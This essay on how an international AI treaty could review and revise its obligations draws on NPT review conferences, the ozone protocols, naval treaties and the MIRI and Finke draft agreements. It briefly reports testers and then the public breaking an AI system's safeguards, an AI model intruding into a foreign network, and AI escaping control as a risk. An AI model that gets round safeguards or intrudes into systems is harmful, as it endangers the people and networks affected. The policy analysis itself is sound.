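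He also describes how trying to solve one of these problems can worsen another. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can make both detection and spying more effective.

Inspectors could not settle some claims even with generous access. They can confirm that a developer employs trained overseers, but the Parties would still have to judge whether its oversight is "adequate". Searching every known site would not prove that no others exist. Slow verification is little better than none for dangerous training runs, because discovering one after the developer has finished and copied the model would be too late to save the agreement.

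The parties to an agreement have to decide how much doubt about compliance they will tolerate. In early 1963, before they settled for the partial test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science. AI negotiators could reduce such disputes by agreeing in advance what size of training run the verification system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Experts from both sides could then test the system against those requirements before either government alleges a violation.

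## What review conferences do and how often they succeed

Under most treaties, the Parties decide at a review conference how to respond to the findings of self-reports and inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has one of the longest records, with eleven conferences since 1975. Only four ended with a final document that everyone present accepted, and the last three did not.

### Inside one conference

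Article VIII of the treaty provides for a conference every five years to review how the treaty is operating, but does not specify what the conference should produce. Since 1995 the Parties have also expected each conference to agree on what to do next. An explainer from VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, describes the stages of the review process.

A committee open to all Parties prepares for the conference over three years, meeting for two weeks each year to settle the dates, president, agenda and rules. It is also supposed to recommend decisions to the conference, but the Parties have never agreed on any substantive recommendations, because governments do not want to commit themselves before the real bargaining starts. The chairs usually publish summaries in their own names instead.

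The conference lasts four weeks. Governments spend the first few days on speeches about their aims. For roughly the next two weeks, three committees deal with disarmament, the spread of weapons, and peaceful nuclear energy. Delegates compare governments' actions with their commitments under the treaty and from earlier conferences, and each chair drafts a report. No committee has adopted a substantive report since 2000. Even when delegates are nearly satisfied with the text on nuclear energy, they withhold agreement until the disarmament text is settled.

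In the last week, the president combines the drafts into one document. Several presidents have negotiated the hardest passages with a group of 15 to 25 influential states, which annoys the governments left out. The president normally submits the final version on the last day.

Under the rules, the Parties must make every effort to reach consensus, which means that nobody present formally objects. If they fail, the president must wait 48 hours before holding a vote, which requires a two-thirds majority of those voting. The Parties have never held such a vote, even in 2005, when a dispute over the agenda stalled the conference. One reason is that talks usually run until the final day, which leaves no time for the 48-hour wait. The more important reason is that governments think a document adopted over objections would carry less weight.

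### Whether the conclusions bind anyone

Suppose the conference on the Northland treaty records that safeguards work "reliably" only if they stop 95 attacks in 100. If the treaty gives the conference power to set such a figure, every Party has to apply it. If the treaty doesn't mention such a power, the decision may still count as an agreed interpretation of "reliably".

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a conference decision settles what the Parties understand a treaty to mean only "in so far as it expresses agreement in substance" between them (UN General Assembly, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, 2018). Consensus alone does not prove such agreement, because a government may stay silent out of indifference or politeness. A decision has more weight if it is clear and specific. Lawyers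 presume that a decision interprets the treaty rather than amending it.

Hayashi (2020), in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies this test to the disarmament promises that nuclear conferences adopted in 1995, 2000 and 2010, and finds that they fail it. Some Parties were absent each time; in 2000, 158 of 187 attended. More importantly, the governments disagreed about what they had adopted. Many states without nuclear weapons think Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, requires the promised steps, while the nuclear-armed states consider them optional. An American official said in 2003 that it was a mistake to treat strict adherence to the steps agreed in 2000 as the only way to comply with Article VI.

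Other lawyers disagree, and the Marshall Islands argued in its case against Britain that the documents did interpret Article VI. The absences may not matter much, since the Netherlands has argued that a decision taken under the proper rules can count even if some Parties stayed away. The disagreement over substance is harder to overcome. Drafters of an AI agreement can avoid this dispute by stating in the treaty which kinds of conference decisions will bind every Party.

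### Eleven nuclear conferences

The outcomes and causes below come mainly from *The False Binary* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026), a history of the conferences up to 2022, and *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

| Year | Outcome | What shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Consensus declaration | The president wrote most of it, and governments attached reservations |
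| 1980 | None | Anger at slow disarmament |
| 1985 | Consensus declaration | Delegates set out their disagreement over a nuclear test ban separately |
| 1990 | None | The test ban |
| 1995 | No review of the past, but a package of decisions | The Parties had to decide how long the treaty would last |
| 2000 | Consensus on both past and future | Compromise on thirteen disarmament steps |
| 2005 | None | American refusal to treat the thirteen steps as a baseline, among other disputes |
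| 2010 | Consensus on 64 future actions only | The president issued the review of the past in his own name |
| 2015 | None | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | None | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | None | Wording about Iran, among other disputes |

Four of the eleven NPT review conferences produced a consensus final document. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* counts only the 2000 conference as a full success, because the other three documents came with reservations, recorded disagreements or a review that not everyone had accepted.

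The 1995 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed by the usual standard but may have been the most important. The treaty's first 25 years were ending, and the nuclear-armed states badly wanted to extend it indefinitely. In return, the other governments got a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East. Once the treaty became permanent, they no longer had that leverage.

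### The thirteen steps of 2000

The 2000 conference began under poor political conditions. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons two years earlier, and the US Senate had rejected the test ban treaty. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, relations between the major powers were at their worst since the Cold War. Delegates at the preparatory meetings had not agreed on any recommendations.

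A group of middle-sized countries including Brazil, Egypt, Ireland and South Africa had been promoting a disarmament programme since 1998 that many people had dismissed as unrealistic. The nuclear-armed states accepted much of it at the conference. The final document listed thirteen practical steps for carrying out Article VI, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by those states to eliminate their arsenals.

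The steps set almost no dates. Critics called this a weakness, and the Acronym Institute thought they might be right, but it judged that the nuclear powers would not have accepted a timetable. UNIDIR quotes a view from the time that the wording was ambiguous enough for "all sides to claim victory". The governments soon found that they had interpreted the steps differently.

| Promise in 2000 | What happened |
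|---|---|
| Bring the test ban treaty into force early | Still not in force in 2026 |
| Preserve and strengthen the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Complete a joint American, Russian and international system for checking surplus weapons material | Washington and Moscow halted it in 2002 |
| Negotiate a verifiable ban on producing nuclear material for weapons | Talks stalled, and the United States rejected verification in 2004 |
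| Eliminate nuclear arsenals | About 12,000 warheads remained in January 2025 |

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes most of these reversals as a systematic retreat by the administration of George W. Bush, which took office eight months after the conference. The document set no consequences for such a retreat. At the 2005 conference, the American delegation would not reaffirm the steps, and the meeting produced only a technical report on its own activities.

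The 2010 action plan reaffirmed the steps, and governments without nuclear weapons still use them to judge progress. A list of promises can thus remain a standard for criticism after a government hostile to it has left office, even if it did not change what that government did.

### How the 2026 conference failed

The conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. On the first day the American delegation objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. Iran wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had also kept inspectors out of the sites that American aircraft bombed in June 2025.

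The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft very early and kept removing whatever governments could not accept. By the last day, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the text no longer mentioned Iran's "non-compliance" or North Korea's weapons programme. It also no longer directly called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, their expired arms treaty.

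The remaining eight pages still included the sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping it and that Iran refused to accept it, especially since the draft no longer included the condemnation of the attacks. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and he would not put the document forward. He called the Iran paragraph a very important reason but also mentioned difficulties with other sections.

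Because Viet never submitted the text, no government had to object to it formally. This kept the president neutral, but it also left no official record of who had refused what. An AI conference could require any government that blocks a text to identify the sentence it rejects and explain why, which would at least give the next conference a starting point.

### Whether a missing document means failure

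Viet called the third failure in a row disastrous. Diplomats who had chaired the conference's preparatory meetings had warned beforehand that another failure would damage the treaty's credibility. Russia's foreign ministry, however, did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). Russia had blocked the previous document, so it had reason to play down the failure.

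Independent writers also doubt that the document is the right measure of success. Hartwell and Spilman find no clear relationship between a consensus document and later progress. Governments ignored much of what they agreed in 2000, while proposals from the failed 1990 conference later contributed to stronger nuclear inspections. The failed 2022 conference still set up a working group on improving the review process. LCNP (2022), an American lawyers' group, argued that the document that failed in 2022 contained very little concrete disarmament. In its view, the nuclear-armed states' failure to keep their earlier promises does more damage than the loss of the document.

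The chemical weapons treaty supports this more relaxed view. Its first three review conferences reached consensus, but those of 2018 and 2023 did not, largely because of disputes over the use of chemical weapons in Syria. The treaty's inspectors continued their work anyway, and in July 2023, seven weeks after the second failure, the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons, the last remaining stockpile declared by the treaty's members.

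The biological weapons conference of 2001 had worse consequences. Governments had spent more than six years negotiating a protocol on inspections when the United States rejected the draft in July. At the review conference that December, delegates were close to agreeing on a final declaration, but on the last day the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol. The conference's president suspended the meeting for almost a year to avoid a complete breakdown. When delegates returned in November 2002, they settled for yearly meetings on a few narrow topics.

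Nuclear and chemical inspections continue between review conferences because inspectors do not need a new final document to visit a site. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectorate, so its Parties depended on negotiation to create one.

A review conference can also be useful when it ends without agreement, because a fixed date makes governments prepare a position, brief ministers and answer critics in public. But this benefit is difficult to measure, and it would not be enough for an AI agreement. The duty not to acquire nuclear weapons has meant much the same since 1970, whereas a duty tied to a particular AI test may be obsolete within a year. If an AI review conference fails, the Parties could be left with terms that no longer cover the dangerous models. The basic duties, the testing and the reporting should therefore continue without a conference's approval, and the treaty should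 specify what happens to an outdated term if delegates cannot agree.

### The veto and a way around it

A consensus rule gives every government present a veto. Suppose 130 governments attend, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding the final text unacceptable. If their objections are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one government will object (1 − 0.995¹³⁰). Under a two-thirds rule, it would take 44 objections to defeat the text.

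A veto also lets two governments bring an unrelated dispute into the conference. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the last three NPT review conferences, and argues that the meetings should not focus on such issues. At an AI conference, the equivalent might be a dispute over Taiwan or export controls on chips. Drafters could limit the agenda to the agreement's duties, but a determined government can usually connect its grievance to one of them.

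In 2007, a group of governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, began negotiating outside the existing forum, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That forum worked by consensus, so any government could veto a decision, and it was making no progress. According to Wan and colleagues, the new negotiations differed in that governments committed to the goal before they began, gave themselves two years, allowed voting, and included campaign groups.

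It worked quickly, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. They did not need to vote, because governments with objections knew that others could outvote them and so had reason to compromise. The old forum kept working on a weaker agreement until 2011, when that effort also failed.

The drawback was that the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues still consider the treaty worthwhile because it has made using the weapons more damaging to a country's reputation, and they recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons.

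A treaty without the largest powers suits cluster munitions better than advanced AI. Many countries owned cluster munitions, so such a treaty still removed a large number of them. An AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the dangerous models. A coalition could still set conditions for models sold in its members' markets, but those conditions would not affect models that developers use only internally.

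Voting can help even in an agreement that includes the largest powers. A majority could safely decide the agenda, the dates, which experts to hear and whether to ask a government for more information. This would prevent one delegation from paralysing the meeting before it reaches the substance, as happened in 2005. But if a majority outvoted Washington or Beijing on a new duty, the outvoted government would probably ignore it.

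### How often to meet

Article XXI of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required the United States to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider what changes "possible technical and scientific developments" had made necessary. The treaty had capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not of cruisers, and navies competed to build large cruisers. The Parties met in London in 1930, before the eight years were up, and Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on cruiser limits. The conference also extended the definition of an aircraft carrier to include ships below 10,000 tons, which the original definition had left out.

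*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a much shorter interval for AI. The draft treaty would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. Its parties would meet at least once a year to review both thresholds and discuss other threats from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has proposed a review every three years.

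METR has found that the length of task leading models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows how much that length would grow between meetings if this continued, starting from a one-hour task and counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Interval | Growth | A one-hour task becomes | Who uses or proposes the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3-fold | 3 hours | |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 10 hours | Miotti |
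| 3 years | 1,000-fold | Half a working year | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 5 years | 100,000-fold | 50 working years | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 8 years | 100-million-fold | 50,000 working years | Washington Naval Treaty |

This is only an illustration, because nobody could time a person on a task of 50 working years, and the trend may slow down or speed up long before then. But a review interval that suited battleships, which took years to build, is too long for a technology whose measured abilities can grow tenfold in a year.

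Meeting more often also has drawbacks. The nuclear treaty's preparatory meetings and conference take ten weeks in every five-year cycle. If an AI agreement needed ten weeks of meetings every year, delegates would spend almost a fifth of their time in session, and small countries could not spare the staff. Governments also need time to pass laws and gather results before anyone can judge whether a change has worked. A one-week conference every year, with test results and national reports circulated a month ahead, is a reasonable compromise.

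Frequent meetings achieve little if the delegates lack the power to act. If training keeps becoming six times more efficient each year, the conference in Miotti's draft would have to cut the upper threshold to a sixth of its original level at its first meeting to keep covering the same abilities. The draft lets the conference "discuss possible changes" but gives the power to adjust the thresholds to an international agency, which the Parties would still have to negotiate. The articles on the conference include no voting rule, so until the agency existed, a single government might be able to block a change.

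### Meetings after an incident

Even with annual conferences, governments might have to wait eleven months to meet about an AI agent's attack on a foreign network. Older treaties let governments call a special meeting, but the rules for calling one differ greatly.

| Treaty | Who can call a meeting | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Any Party that thinks changed circumstances have materially affected its security | None |
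| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Any Party, with the support of a majority | Six months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any Party, with the support of one third | 30 days, unless the request specifies otherwise |

The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety did not hold their extraordinary meeting on the March 2011 Fukushima accident until August 2012. At a regular meeting a few weeks after the accident, they had agreed to hold it and allowed time for governments to reassess their plants first. At the growth rate METR estimates, the length of task that AI models can complete would increase nearly thirtyfold over a delay that long.

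The chemical weapons rule worked much faster. At the end of May 2018, Britain and ten other countries requested a special session after chemical attacks in Syria and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. The session opened on 26 June, and the next day the members voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia opposed the decision but could not block it. Five months later, the regular review conference failed to reach consensus on a final document.

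Miotti's draft includes an international hotline between leaders, but its articles on conferences do not provide for an emergency session. An AI agreement could add a clause like this:

> A Party may call an extraordinary meeting if an AI system operated from another Party's territory has entered or damaged a computer system in its own. Any three Parties may call one for any other serious AI incident. The secretariat shall hold a video meeting within 72 hours of the request and an in-person meeting within 14 days. The Party where the system was developed or operated shall bring the activity logs and a technical expert who can explain them. The meeting may, by two-thirds of those voting, request a joint test of the system and recommend precautions to all Parties. A Party may call only one meeting on its own in any twelve months.

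Under this clause, Australia could have called a meeting about the OpenAI model's intrusion in June 2026, although it might have decided a phone call was enough. The yearly limit discourages governments from using meetings to harass rivals, but a victim of repeated attacks could still call another meeting if two other Parties supported it.

The purpose of the 72-hour meeting would be to find out whether the system was still running, whether other countries were exposed and whether anyone had mistaken the intrusion for a deliberate attack. It would be too early to establish what went wrong, but two weeks later experts could compare the developer's logs with the victim's. The developer's government could vote against a joint test but could not prevent the meeting.

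## Changing the obligations without reopening the treaty

An emergency meeting can recommend precautions, but it usually cannot change the Parties' obligations. If the Parties to the Northland treaty want its clause to cover attacks on water systems as well as electricity grids, they have to change the treaty. The procedure they use determines how soon the new duty applies and which Parties it binds.

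| Route | Who decides | Whom it binds | Usual time | How a Party can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | The Parties vote, then each ratifies | Only those that ratify | Two years or more | Vote for the change and never ratify it |
| Technical adjustment | The Parties, usually by a large majority | Every Party, or every Party that does not opt out | Under a year | Pass off a new duty as a technical detail |
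| Later protocol | The governments that negotiate it | Only those that join | Two years to several decades | Cite the coming protocol as a reason to do nothing yet |
| Expert body | Officials or scientists whom the Parties appoint | Every Party, unless governments can overrule the body | Days to months | Appoint loyal experts |
| Expiry with renewal | The Parties, on a fixed date | Those that renew | The length of the term | Demand a price for renewing |

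An agreement can combine several of these routes. Drafters usually reserve amendment for the basic duties and use a faster procedure for the details, so they have to decide which terms count as details. Domestic legislators already treat a compute threshold as a detail. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act leaves revisions of its threshold to the EU AI Office. But a parliament can overrule its own agency, whereas a government in a treaty may have to accept an expert body's decision or withdraw.

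### How the ozone agreements tightened

The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer did not require governments to cut ozone-depleting substances. Governments promised research, exchanges of information and "appropriate measures". They also promised to control activities "should it be found" that these were causing damage or were likely to, but the convention gave nobody the job of making that finding, so on its own this promise might never have obliged anyone to act.

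The convention also allowed for protocols, and governments adopted the first in September 1987. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limited CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years longer.

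The protocol included a procedure for changing these figures without ratification:

1. At least every four years, starting in 1990, the Parties assess the limits. They convene panels of scientific, technical and economic experts at least a year beforehand.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The Parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they account for at least half of the Parties' total consumption.
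4. Six months after official notice of the decision, it binds every Party, including those that voted against it.

The Parties used the procedure in 1990 and again in 1992. The table shows how much of their 1986 consumption of CFCs developed countries could keep under the original schedule and after each adjustment. The adjusted figures come from the United Nations Environment Programme's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) and *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992).

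| Year | Under the 1987 schedule | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0, except essential uses |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0, except essential uses |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0, except essential uses |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0, except essential uses |

In five years, a plan to halve consumption by 1998 became a plan to end nearly all of it by 1996. The London schedule was briefly looser than the original, because it dropped the 20% cut due in 1993 in exchange for much deeper cuts later. The Parties also agreed in London to meet again in 1992 with the aim of speeding up the cuts, which they did.

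At the London meeting in June 1990, the Parties adopted both the adjustments and a formal amendment. The adjustments took effect eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The Parties needed an amendment to add new chemicals and a fund for developing countries. It took effect only in August 1992, 25 months after adoption, and only for governments that had ratified it.

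UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the latest in 2018. The adjustment procedure only partly explains this record. Evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone over Antarctica grew stronger after 1985, and manufacturers found substitutes. These developments helped governments agree on changes, and the procedure let them act on that agreement quickly.

### Why the ozone procedure may not suit AI

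The full ozone cycle takes two years, with a year for the panels, six months' notice of a proposal and six months before the decision takes effect. That is too slow for AI, because at METR's estimated pace the time horizon of models would grow about a hundredfold in that time. But much of the delay is avoidable. A standing panel could report every three months, and the Parties could vote two weeks later and give developers 30 days to comply.

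The differences between CFCs and AI are harder to get around. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whenever a factory makes it, so a limit in tonnes kept its meaning, while a compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals, but a government that wants the most capable AI has no harmless substitute. Governments may also believe that AI could decide a war, which none believed about CFCs.

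This last difference affects whether governments will accept being outvoted. The original ozone rule weighted votes by consumption. The London amendment instead required separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, as UNEP records. An AI agreement could weight votes by computing power, for example by requiring support from two-thirds of the Parties, together holding at least half of all the Parties' AI chips. A country with 55% of the chips would then have a veto, and one with 25% would not. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept having no veto. If both have one, adjustment can still save the months that ratification takes, but it cannot overcome a disagreement between them.

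*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) contrasts AI with ozone depletion, which was slow enough for governments to spend the first stage on research, with no restrictions in force. AI is moving too fast for that, so Finke would apply restrictions from the first day and have the Parties work out later what would justify loosening them.

### A nuclear safety amendment that failed

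The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no equivalent of the ozone adjustments. The Parties can amend its text by consensus at a review meeting. They can also call a special conference, which can adopt an amendment by a vote of two-thirds of all Parties if consensus fails. An amendment binds only the Parties that ratify it.

After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring new nuclear plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for years. Governments would also have to apply these objectives when they looked for improvements to existing plants. In 2014 the Parties voted to send the proposal to a special conference, which met in Vienna in February 2015.

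The United States and Russia were among the governments that opposed the proposed amendment. Rebuilding old reactors to a new standard could be very expensive, and the Americans also argued that ratification would be slow and uneven, leaving some countries with different obligations from others. The conference did not adopt the amendment. Instead, the Parties unanimously approved the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not binding. It calls for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing plants, which is close to what the convention already required.

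The declaration did have one practical use. The Parties agreed to report on how they were applying its principles, so other governments could ask about this in the peer review. An AI conference that cannot pass an amendment could likewise add a question to the national reports.

A faster procedure would probably not have saved the Swiss proposal, because governments disagreed about who should pay to improve old reactors. In 1990, by contrast, the Parties to the Montreal Protocol had already accepted that CFCs should decline and were mainly deciding how fast. AI negotiators should therefore agree on the kind of duty in the treaty and leave only its level to adjustment. For example, the main text should require developers above a threshold to submit to an audit, with the threshold set in an annex.

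Under the Vienna Convention, a new annex applies after six months to every Party that has not objected in writing. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a government could opt out of a lower threshold just as one of its companies was about to cross it.

### Why governments sign for a limited time

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments often limit an agreement's duration because they do not know who will gain from it. In a 2001 article, she modelled states that sign for a fixed term, see how the benefits are divided and then renegotiate that division.

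Renegotiation can reduce each country's risk without reducing its expected gain. Suppose an AI agreement will make one of two countries better off by 6 units a year and the other worse off by 4, and each is equally likely to be the loser. Over 20 years, each gains 20 units on average but could lose 80. If the two instead renegotiate after five years so that each gains 1 unit a year from then on, the average gain over 20 years is still 20 units, but the worst result is a net loss of 5. A cautious government might refuse the first deal and accept the second.

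Her model also explains why states do not renegotiate every year. Bargaining takes time and resources, and if events are noisy, one year's results may be a poor guide to who is really gaining. More uncertainty about the division of gains favours a limited term, while more noise or more demanding negotiations favour a longer one.

Koremenos used the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as her main case. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent from the start, but countries such as West Germany and Italy worried about what it would do to their nuclear industries, and the negotiators settled on an initial 25 years. She later tested the theory on random samples of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. Her 2016 book, *The Continent of International Law*, covers 234 of them. Agreements made under greater uncertainty were more likely to have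 a limited duration, as the theory predicts.

Her argument fits AI well in one respect, because governments cannot be sure whether a cap on training compute would favour the country with better algorithms or the one with more chips to run existing models. But in her model, states renegotiate an agreement that is still worthwhile for both. If one side gains a decisive lead during the first term, it may have no reason to offer the other a better deal.

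### A framework convention for AI

Another way to deal with uncertainty is a framework convention, which leaves the details to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, compare a framework convention for AI with separate treaties on single issues and see two main advantages. A framework convention could bring together governments that might otherwise form rival blocs, such as one led by the United States that concentrates on model safety and another led by China that emphasises shared benefits. It would also avoid fixing detailed rules before anyone knows what AI systems will be able to do, which matters because treaties among many states are hard to amend.

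The main drawback is delay. Villalobos and Maas compare how long after each framework convention its protocols or later agreements took effect.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Gap between their dates of entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
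| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

The ozone agreements are the exception. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who explains that governments tend to choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and that the same deadlock then slows the protocols. Some governments also treat the general duties as the most they have to do.

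They therefore propose a hybrid convention. On issues where governments already agree, it would contain specific duties and a way to verify them from the start. On other issues, it would list the protocols that the Parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. It could also make access to markets or to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance.

A deadline for negotiating a protocol is useful, but it cannot make governments agree or ratify. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, one of the hybrids that Villalobos and Maas mention, set detailed rules on shipping waste and left liability for damage to a protocol. The Parties adopted that protocol in 1999, but it was still not in force 25 years later. An AI convention would need a default for each missed deadline, such as an interim rule already written into an annex.

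The proposal also depends on finding duties that governments already agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but these adjectives do not require any particular action from a developer. A ban on releasing models that help novices make biological weapons is a better candidate for the specific part.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is called a framework convention, but it has not begun this process for the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that eight jurisdictions in its sample negotiated or signed the convention, but that doing so gave them no obligations aimed at general-purpose AI.

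### MIRI's rules for revision

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies on delegation instead of protocols. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full draft, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and MIRI's *Summary* describes this council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the United States and China.

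The draft sets out three procedures for changing its terms, which differ in speed. Amending the main articles requires council consensus. A technical body can change thresholds and definitions, but any council member can veto the change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the new figure lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The technical body would also test models trained below the banned level to see whether the thresholds need to change. A review conference open to all Parties would meet every three years, though Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may have to be shorter.

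The version in *Treaty Revision Process*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distributes the power differently. An amendment needs every Party's acceptance or, if the council recommends it, 90 days without a rejection. Technical changes need only a majority of the council.

The first version is faster, but it would let two governments change the duties of a hundred others, which could only make recommendations. Many countries would hesitate to sign on those terms. The second gives every country a veto over amendments, so a small state could hold up an urgent change to extract a concession.

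Scher and colleagues say that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it, but the rule also makes the agreement harder to tighten. Suppose a new training method makes models below the limit dangerous, and the head of the technical body lowers the limit to 10²³. If either Washington or Beijing withholds approval, the old limit returns after 30 days. The draft makes such a method less likely by restricting research into better algorithms, but the technical body would most need its emergency power if those restrictions failed.

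### Deciding when to loosen a restriction

A relaxation condition, once met, loosens or ends a restriction. Finke examined the exit terms of eight groups of agreements, including those on missiles, battleships, biological weapons and the ozone layer, and found that none specified an achievement that would end the treaty. The terms mostly covered what happens when a state wants to leave before the goal has been reached.

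Finke's study assumes a cap on training compute that the NATO countries and China have accepted, while some less advanced countries stay out. It judges each possible condition by four criteria, listed here in Finke's suggested order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to game it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a government can still change course if its own view of the danger changes.
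- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one state withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
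| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the Parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

No condition is both highly accurate and easy to verify. A date is easy to check but does not measure danger. Progress in safety addresses the danger directly, but experts would have to agree on what counts as enough. Finke gives an example of how a plausible test can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking one AI system's safeguards, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

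The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the score for incidents looks too high. Finke acknowledges that a period without incidents under restrictions is weak evidence that AI would be safe without them. Under this condition, a government that wanted looser limits would also have a reason to hide incidents, which would undermine the self-reports the agreement depends on. An opponent of loosening could cause an incident on purpose.

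Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the Parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. A government could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

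The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the Parties would need to respond before it finished building. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. That is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied.

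### A party that waits for expiry

Suppose one government accepts Finke's terms but intends to resume as soon as it can. It keeps within the compute cap for five years while it buys chips, builds data centres and trains engineers. It finds fault with every condition the new organisation proposes and then declines to extend, all without breaking the agreement.

A government that had lawfully accumulated 320,000 chips before expiry, ten times the number needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example, could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations three months after expiry. Finke recognises that developers might prepare this way and that the restrictions might need to cover preparation, which would make the restrictions harder to enforce.

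Japan did something similar with battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty could end in December 1936 if a Party gave two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. By then its navy had already begun planning the *Yamato*, a battleship far larger than the treaty allowed. Construction started in 1937.

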